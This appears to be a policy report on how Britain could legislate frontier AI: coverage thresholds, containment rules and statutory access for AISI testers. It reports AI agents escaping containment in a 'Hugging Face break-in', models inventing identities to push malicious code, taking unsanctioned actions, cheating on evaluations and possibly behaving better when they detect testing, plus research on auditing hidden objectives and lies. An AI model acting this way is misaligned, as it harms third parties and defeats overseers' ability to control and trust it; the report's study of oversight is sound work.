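2. No statutory power to get access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models
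9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

A British copy of SB 53 would fill the gaps on incidents and whistleblowers, at least in outline. It would partly fill the gaps on defining risk, internal use and evidence before release, because developers would have to write down their assessments, but nobody would have to approve them. The other five gaps would stay open. A government that accepts the committee's list therefore needs a much stronger law than California's.

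The committee doubted that one law could do everything. It set out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This is reasonable, but listing five approaches also lets ministers start with the easiest.

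The government has so far chosen the international approach. Its formal reply to the committee is due in January 2027. At the hearing on 30 November, Burnham said people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed, and Byrne told him that Burnham's four principles echoed the report. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) turns those principles into "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency, and announces a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. It asks developers to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation. The only bill it promises is the cyber-security bill. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a legal duty to allow testing.

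#### Who decides which risks are unacceptable

Under SB 53 and the Seoul commitments, each developer decides how much risk is too much. The committee wants the government to decide, with researchers advising it and Parliament holding it to account. The government should make this decision because the people who would bear the risk never agreed to a company's framework.

Defining unacceptable risk is harder. Rough points out that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. For factories and nuclear plants, British safety regulators treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most that a member of the public should have to bear. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Parliament could instead define unacceptable risk by what a model can do. For example, a law could forbid a developer to offer a model that gives an untrained person substantial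 help in making a nerve agent, unless its safeguards survive a set number of hours of attack by experts. Testers can check whether a model meets such a rule, but a list of these rules covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

#### Training and internal use

The committee also wants controls on training and internal deployment, with containment that the authorities can enforce. The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for this, because it happened during a test, when a rule about releases would not have applied. Another is AISI's view, expressed with great uncertainty in its letter to the prime minister, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

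A containment rule might require developers to test agents on machines that can't reach the internet, keep logs that the agents can't alter, and give someone outside the project the authority to stop a test. British inspectors could check this at Google DeepMind in London. For developers that train in California, Britain would have to make containment a condition of selling the model to British customers, much as Australia plans to apply its standards wherever a company trains. Officials would then have to rely on the developer or an auditor to certify compliance. If every developer is certified as compliant but agents are still regularly reported to have escaped abroad, the rule isn't working.

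### A rulebook or a general duty

A rulebook specifies which tests developers must run, how they must store the weights and when they must report. The committee also recommends a general duty to prevent harm, which specifies the result and leaves developers to work out how to achieve it. Developers could not meet a duty to prevent all harm, since a model that can write a letter can write a threatening one. The duty therefore has to be limited, for example to doing everything reasonable to prevent harm.

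Britain has half a century of experience with this in workplace safety. By the early 1970s, factories, mines and farms worked under nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations. The Robens committee found that there was too much law and much of it was out of date. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put a general duty on employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Deaths of employees at work have since fallen by more than 80%, though partly because so many mines and factories closed.

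The Hugging Face incident shows how a rulebook differs from a general duty. If a rulebook had required that agents under test have no internet connection, leaving one open would have been an obvious breach. But the regulator would have no case if OpenAI had followed the rule and the agents had found another way out. Under a general duty, the regulator would ask whether a careful developer would have noticed the message board and closed it. This test covers every route out, including ones nobody foresaw, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue about the answer for years.

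Companies can plan around a rulebook. This also helps somewhat with access, since GovAI's evidence on delayed releases suggests that uncertainty about what a law requires keeps models out of a market. A new general duty is most uncertain in its first years, before courts have ruled on it. SB 53 should be very predictable because each company writes its own rules, but the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even those rules can be uncertain.

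Rulebooks go out of date quickly, however. New York's act will take effect 18 months after the legislature passed the first version, and several generations of models will have come out by then. Secondary legislation is faster to amend than a statute, but ministers still have to consult and draft. A general duty needs no amendment when researchers invent a better test, because what counts as reasonable changes with it. Under SB 53, a developer can update its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change. This design is the quickest to update, but it lets the developer lower its standards as well as raise them.

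A company can evade a rulebook by satisfying its words while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. A model trained to do well on a prescribed safety test could likewise pass without being safe. A general duty has no fixed test to exploit, but companies can easily ignore it if the regulator lacks the staff or evidence to prove a breach. A rulebook is probably failing if every developer passes and serious incidents continue. Several years of incidents without a single enforcement case would be a warning sign that a general duty is failing.

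Under the 1974 act, once a prosecutor shows that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule would suit frontier AI particularly well, because developers hold nearly all the evidence about their models, including the logs, and the rule would make them produce it.

The act also lets the safety regulator approve codes of practice, with ministers' consent. An employer may depart from a code, but after an accident it must show that it met the duty in some other way. A frontier law could work the same way, with a short general duty in the statute and a code that the regulator revises every year. Most of the first code could come from the best of the developers' own frameworks. Developers would get a fairly safe way to comply, and a company with a better method could use it without waiting for Parliament.

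## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Most frontier laws decide whom they cover with a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so duties can begin before the model exists. Legislators also assumed that more computation means a more capable model, which was a fair assumption in 2023 but is now a poor one.

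### The thresholds in force

| | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations | None; the European Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| New York (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ | State-of-the-art technology, and a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights |

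The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. CSIS reports that the documentation and copyright duties start at this threshold, and the heavier duties start at 10²⁵. A developer above the higher threshold can still try to persuade the Commission that its model is not dangerous.

California's legislators raised the revenue threshold, originally $100 million, in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology now sends the legislature recommended changes each year, after reviewing thresholds used elsewhere and consulting academics and industry (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

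Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company whose system meets the Act's definition may have to carry out a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. A system must meet all the conditions at once, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, so the definition is narrower than California's. Before the decree was final, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticised compute thresholds as blunt. The definition's narrowness seems a more pressing problem, because officials reportedly said when the Act took effect that no model anywhere met it, which would leave the government with no practice in applying its own rule.

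Some summaries, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* and one from CSIS, mistakenly give the compute thresholds in operations per second, which measures speed, when the laws count total operations. A law that copied this mistake would cover no one, because even 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform only about 10²⁰ operations per second, far below the thresholds.

### Estimating a model's training compute

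The usual estimate is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the EU threshold but under a quarter of California's. The same model would need about 83 trillion training tokens to cross California's threshold.

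Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count when calculating training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the same 20 trillion tokens. An official who multiplied by the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly put the model above every threshold in the table.

Developers rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have to guess. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on 60 tokens for each, which implies about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. He lowered his guess from 3 × 10²⁶ after Anthropic disclosed new information. Since even a knowledgeable outsider can be wrong by a factor of about four, enough to put a model on the wrong side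 of California's threshold, a regulator needs the developer's own count.

### Later training, distillation and use

The formula works well for the first long training run but less well for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. If the 200-billion-parameter model generates ten trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, its total rises by 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to 4 × 10²⁵.

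California counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It is less clear whether discarded attempts count. The preamble to the EU Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

This matters for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model writes five trillion tokens, and a 20-billion-parameter model trains on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Adding the operations used to write the text brings the total to 2.6 × 10²⁴, still only about a quarter of the EU threshold. New York's legislators considered a special tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but dropped it. CSIS pointed out that developers could find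 another way to make small, powerful models, and the tier would have missed those models.

Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it answers requests. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first or makes many attempts. If customers have the 200-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens a day, it will use as much computation in 60 days as its first training run did. Adding this computation to the legal count would be a mistake, though, because it would mostly measure how much people use the model for routine tasks such as writing emails.

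### Anthropic's December disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thought better algorithms might let a developer stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

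Because of the word "most," the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line, as Nesov noted. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer under California's law, and Anthropic treats itself as one. But the law requires release reports only for models above 10²⁶. A company can therefore be covered by the law and still release an excellent model at 8 × 10²⁵ without a report.

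Older models show the same problem. CSIS wrote that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and three above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). Those three came out in 2025, and none was still among the leaders. OpenAI's o3 was not one of the three, yet it scores 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. If Epoch's estimates are right, a 10²⁶ threshold covers GPT-4.5 but misses the more capable o3.

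Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blamed the 10²⁶ FLOP training-compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That may be only part of the reason, and a lower threshold might have changed nothing. California officials said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting requirements (Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), and the law generally counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody is hurt.

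### How long a lower line would last

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the threshold to affect Anthropic, his own company, more than most, because he thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but the threshold could still become outdated.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls, ranging from a factor of a little under three to about four each year. At those rates, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in 20 to 27 months. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023. If the computation needed has fallen threefold a year, a developer can now match the performance that required 10²⁶ operations then with about 3 × 10²⁴, which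 is below the EU threshold.

Whether the threshold for coverage should keep falling depends on the law's purpose. If Parliament is worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a nerve agent, the threshold has to fall as that capability gets cheaper to develop, and the law will eventually cover hundreds of small developers. If Parliament mainly wants to watch the newest and least understood models, it can leave older capabilities to other laws and cover only the leading developers, though compute is a poor way to identify them.

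Every few months, a regulator can check whether the law's coverage threshold is too high by counting how many of the ten most capable models in AISI's tests the law covers. If it covers only four, the threshold is too high. Many safety reports from small companies whose models have no dangerous capabilities would be a sign that the threshold is too low.

### Tests based on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that legal duties should apply to companies instead of individual models, with research spending as one possible trigger. The law would identify the few companies with enough money to work at the frontier and cover everything they train, including unreleased models and models trained with little computation.

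California's revenue test doesn't do this. Companies must meet it in addition to the compute threshold, so it can only reduce the number of companies covered. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes something in between. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies these rules to four invented companies. The last column uses Anthropic's revenue and spending tests without the compute threshold.

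| Company | EU threshold | California (large developers) | Anthropic's proposal | Money tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns billions from AI; largest model took 8 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Earns nothing yet; spends $2 billion on research; sells no model, but trained one with 3 × 10²⁵ | Probably only from release | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up that spends $50 million; best model took 6 × 10²⁴ | Only if designated | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
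| Carmaker that spends $3 billion on driving software; no model above 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The money tests close the gap that Anthropic disclosed, because a large developer can't avoid coverage by training efficiently. They also cover the carmaker by mistake, which legislators could fix by covering only companies that train general-purpose models. Anthropic's compute condition also excludes the carmaker, but it will become less effective as training becomes more efficient, and Anthropic says a capability threshold may eventually be needed.

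Companies could avoid a threshold based on "AI-derived revenue" by changing how they classify their sales. Google uses AI throughout its search business, so its AI-derived revenue could be a few billion dollars or most of what it earns. Google would be covered either way, but a company with $450 million in declared AI revenue would have a good reason to classify some of its sales as something else. Research spending is harder to hide from investors, and a test based on it would also cover a rich laboratory with no product.

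The main weakness is the start-up in the third row. Michigan's bill is meant to reach such companies by covering developers that spend over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in a year, but it would still miss a start-up with $50 million. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may need another law.

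Developers' proposals won't settle questions of coverage for legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's plan for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on whom the rules would cover or how to measure coverage.

### Measuring capability directly

A law could instead cover any model that scores above a set level on an index of AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no good scale of AI capability exists, since one more point on an index doesn't always mean the same improvement. This is a serious problem for measuring the speed of progress, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which is only used to determine whether a model is above or below it.

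Uncertainty about scores near the threshold matters more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range from about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best unreleased model on the company's own version of the index. A fixed threshold would also go out of date. A threshold of 170 on Anthropic's version would have narrowly excluded Fable 5 in June 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra and three newer Claude models were above it. A rule covering models within ten points of the best public model would last longer.

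OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use pretraining loss, among other measures, to set limits for themselves. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and developers know it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. For example, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its figures can't be compared with anyone else's. A regulator would need to test every developer's models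 on the same secret text.

Tests for specific dangers, such as whether a model can break into a simulated company network, fit the purpose of a frontier law better than any general score. But testers can run them only once a model exists, which is too late to decide who must contain it during training. They work best as a second way to bring models under the law when a test based on the company has missed them.

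### User numbers and designation

Counting users is a bad test for frontier risk, though it makes sense for a law like Canada's C-34, where harm grows with the number of people who talk to a chatbot. A user threshold would cover a popular homework app built on another company's model, but not Mythos in a trusted-access release to a few dozen organisations. An unreleased model has no customers, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The EU Act uses reach as just one ground for designating a model, and treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of it.

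Designation by a minister or regulator can cover an efficient start-up that falls below every financial threshold. Ministers might never use the power, as with the British Treasury's power over technology suppliers to banks, or they might use it against a company they have quarrelled with. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for decisions would reduce both risks. The power isn't working if AISI finds that an uncovered model matches the covered ones and nobody designates it within a few weeks.

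Designation is also slow. Britain's competition authority can designate large technology companies for special duties after an investigation of up to nine months. Its investigation of Google's search business ran from January to October 2025. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, two months later. A frontier regulator would need to decide within perhaps 30 days, with basic duties such as record-keeping applying in the meantime. It would therefore be better to cover the largest companies automatically and use designation for exceptions.

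### Open-weight and modified models

An open-weight model takes as much computation to train as a closed one, so the same tests can cover its developer. Coverage is harder to decide when someone else modifies the model. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

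Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than training it. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would use 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, 1/200,000 of the original training. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have missed such a change, because it would have covered modified models only if the extra work took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Thresholds like this sensibly exempt a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but also someone who deliberately makes a model willing to explain how to grow a pathogen.

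California's law creates the opposite doubt. It covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and the computation used for later modifications counts toward the threshold. A start-up that slightly adapts an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could wonder whether it has trained a frontier model. A clearer rule would cover anyone who publishes or sells a modified model after removing safeguards against severe harm, however little computation that took, but exempt ordinary adaptation.

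### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic's figures include three models that it had not released by December. The latest of these scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A law that covers models only once they are on sale would therefore not have covered the company's most capable model.

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU Act reaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, was less sure that the rules covered the model OpenAI blamed. A smaller country can avoid this dispute by covering any company that meets the size test and offers a general-purpose model to local customers, and applying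 the duties to all of that company's models, including those used only internally. If officials keep learning of unreleased models from the press before the developer reports them, the definition is probably too narrow or the developer is ignoring it.

### A local developer just below the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning then adds 15%, bringing the total to about 1.04 × 10²⁵. If crossing the threshold triggers all the duties at once, the company may well cut the last stage of training short, which could reduce the model's safety training as well as its capability.

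Ministers will be tempted to set the threshold just high enough to exempt their country's leading AI company. That is defensible if the company's models are far from the frontier and foreign developers of the same size are also exempt. Exempting local companies by name would give the US government the grounds it is looking for to claim discrimination.

Phasing the duties in would be better. A developer could file a one-page notice of its compute, spending and test results when it reaches half the threshold, and have a year to meet the full duties after crossing the threshold. The notices would also reveal when companies are avoiding the duties. If several companies report compute totals of 9.7 or 9.8 × 10²⁴ and none reports 1.1 × 10²⁵, they are deliberately staying just under the threshold, and the regulator should test those models itself.

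## Getting information and access to models

A regulator that wants to test an unreleased model, or to know how much computation went into it, needs access or information from the developer. It can demand either one, wait for the developer to publish information, or hear from the developer's staff.

### Six ways to learn what a developer knows

Published reports are the weakest source, because the developer chooses what goes into them and has to leave out anything that would help an attacker. But they are free to the regulator, and outsiders can check some of the claims against the product. Regular filings to a government, such as the summaries of internal use that California collects, can be more candid because competitors never see them. The government can also use them to ask a company the same questions every quarter, such as how many agents ran with internet access and how often staff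 had to stop one. However, officials have to think of the right questions months before they matter.

An information notice lets the regulator demand an answer as soon as a question comes up. But documents rarely explain why somebody made a decision, so the regulator also needs the power to interview the engineers involved. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom both powers over social media companies, but no British body has them over frontier developers as such.

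The Hugging Face break-in shows how little outsiders may learn without these powers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. A regulator with a notice could have asked further questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

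Staff can report a problem that the regulator would never have thought to ask about. British employment law already protects workers who tell their employer, an MP or an official body on a published list about a crime or a danger to health and safety. The list includes regulators for railways and pensions but none for frontier AI. An engineer in San Francisco is less likely to be covered, because British tribunals usually protect only people with a strong connection to Britain. American trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected crimes to American officials, but it doesn't mention foreign officials.

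A British whistleblower law would therefore mainly help staff at Google DeepMind and in other developers' London offices. The government could still open a secure channel to people anywhere and forbid companies that sell in Britain from punishing or silencing those who use it. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares for criticising the company, and it dropped them only after journalists exposed them. One employee's report may be mistaken, so it is best used as a reason to send a notice.

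Testing the model is the strongest method, because the tester doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. But how much the tester can prove depends on what the developer hands over.

### Four levels of model access

| Level | What testers get | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model as a customer sees it | Whether a danger appears in response to the testers' own requests |
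| Queries with safeguards removed | A version without filters or training to refuse | What the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards |
| Reasoning records and training details | The text a model writes while working on a problem, plus logs and training data | How the model reached a result, and whether it had already seen the test |
| Internal weights | The model's parameters and the calculations inside it | Whether the model is hiding an ability, and how easily retraining would strip its safeguards |

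Researchers call testing a model through queries "black-box" and testing with access to its weights "white-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a separate category, "outside-the-box", for logs, training data, source code and versions of the model without safeguards. It notes that outside testers often get only query access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared set of names for the levels of access. A law also needs these shared terms, because without them a company could promise "full access" and provide only a customer account.

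*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that queries are the minimum for an informative audit because they give evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that a rigorous audit needs more, so the two papers disagree less about queries than their titles suggest. Suppose a model refuses a thousand requests for help with growing a pathogen. A tester limited to queries learns only that the model refuses those requests. The model may still be able to help someone who words the request more cleverly, and a tester who can turn off the safeguards could discover this quickly.

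In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, teams had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much the weights alone helped.

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate such effects. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far into a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The auditors had three tasks:

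- Estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model.
- Detecting a developer that passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Seeing inside was decisive.
- Spotting lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly.

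The auditors also faced kinds of lies that were not in their training. Deeper access did not always help with these, but using a larger auditor did.

The first two tasks used tiny models with a handful of inputs, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. Still, the results suggest that a regulator doesn't need the weights for every test. To measure bias, it could accept a customer account with a generous query limit. It could then demand internal access only when it suspects that the developer's evidence or the model's answers are deceptive.

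### What AISI gets by agreement

AISI has no legal right to any of these levels. On 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI access to their recent core frontier models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not name Meta or xAI. Microsoft agreed in May to work with AISI on safeguards and on testing for dangerous capabilities. AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, and in July it published a joint assessment with its American counterpart of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

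No law guarantees that testing will happen before a model's release, or sets how many days beforehand it must begin. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them; an American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the Trump administration had reportedly reversed the decision (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

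AISI has become more open about its results. Its first public test results, in May 2024, identified models by colours instead of names. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models but had mostly shared the results with the government and the companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it published findings, including unflattering ones, about named models. But a developer that dislikes a report can decline to provide its next model, so AISI has a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks it to be.

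When AISI disagrees with a developer, it can try to persuade the company, tell ministers or publish. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. The cause could be better training or the newer models noticing that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the models, but AISI can't order the company to provide evidence that would settle the question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ.

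### What AISI found in 2026

AISI tests published in May showed that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. AISI also found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. So if a test finds a dangerous cyber skill in a closed model in January, the government may have only until summer before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

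A round of AISI's own tests went wrong in July. Over four days it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. eWEEK reported that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

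The July figures also show why testers need time. About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. If every run carried that risk, a tester with time for only ten runs would have a more than 40% chance of seeing no such action. With fifty runs, the chance would be little more than 1%.

Some results are hard to interpret because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all its capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to solve a difficult problem by exploiting a flaw in the test. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI believes its manual review has caught every case behind its published results, but doubts that such review will keep up as models improve (The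 Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reviewers can't tell from a score alone whether a model cheated, so they need the full record of what it did.

### The case for a legal right of access

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as the second of its ten gaps and wants the government to close it. AISI's loss of early access to important models in September is good evidence for the committee's position, because Britain had passed no law that developers might have objected to.

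Reynolds and the officials who fear that compulsion would end early cooperation still have a point. Voluntary agreements give AISI access that would be hard to write into a statute. Anthropic let it test an unfinished version of Opus 4.5, and AISI's staff have attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own agents. A compelled company might instead have its lawyers send only what the notice required, on the last day allowed.

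A statute could keep most of that cooperation. It could treat a developer as having met its duty as long as it gives AISI the access they have agreed on. A separate regulator could use the power only when an agreement fails. This would give developers a reason to agree, since the alternative would be less comfortable. Developers without an AISI agreement would face the same duty.

Such a right would be less useful against the US government. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so a British duty triggered by release in Britain would not have covered it. A duty covering every model trained by a company that sells in Britain would have applied, and Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and a White House request. The company might have welcomed a legal reason to refuse the request. If the US government had instead issued an order, as it did in June, Anthropic would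 almost certainly have obeyed it.

Ministers have shifted their position on legislation. In July, Narayan said that it could eventually form part of the government's approach. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*), but in December Reynolds ruled out a testing duty. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already gives ministers one power to make regulations on AI safety. Rough notes that ministers had not used it by October and that it is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content. That focus would make it a poor basis for testing whether a model can hack a power station.

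### Drafting the power

Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act are a good template because British courts and many foreign technology companies already know them. The right-hand column below lists ways a frontier law could adapt them.

| Element | Online Safety Act | Frontier AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ofcom must explain why it wants the information, and its demand must be proportionate | Assessing severe risks and checking compliance, with no use for industrial policy |
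| Scope | Online services, plus others who appear to hold relevant information; Ofcom can watch a service's systems run remotely | All models a covered developer trains, including unreleased ones, and the agents it builds on them |
| Deadline | Ofcom sets it, with at least seven days' warning for remote viewing | Ten working days for most documents; test access 30 days before release |
| Secrecy | Disclosing a company's information without authority can be a crime | The same, but the regulator may publish its conclusions |
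| Security | No special rule for anything like model weights | Weights stay on the developer's machines, and vetted testers work there |
| Appeal | A tribunal hears appeals against fines; companies can challenge a notice by judicial review | A tribunal rules on a disputed notice within ten working days |
| False answers | Up to two years in prison for knowing or reckless falsehoods; a named senior manager can also be liable | The same |

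As eWEEK pointed out, a testing rule has to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has a password, so testers need access to both the base model and the agent.

Developers will worry most about security. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends security clearances for people who test the internals of highly capable models, because their findings could show others how to misuse the models. Testing on the developer's own machines removes the need to send the weights to London, though it lets the developer see what the testers are doing. RUSI advises that security concerns should not obstruct safety-critical testing. Developers can fairly ask the government to meet a high security standard too, since AISI's July incident happened on its own systems.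 AISI has since restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring, and in October it acknowledged that some of the security work was unfinished.

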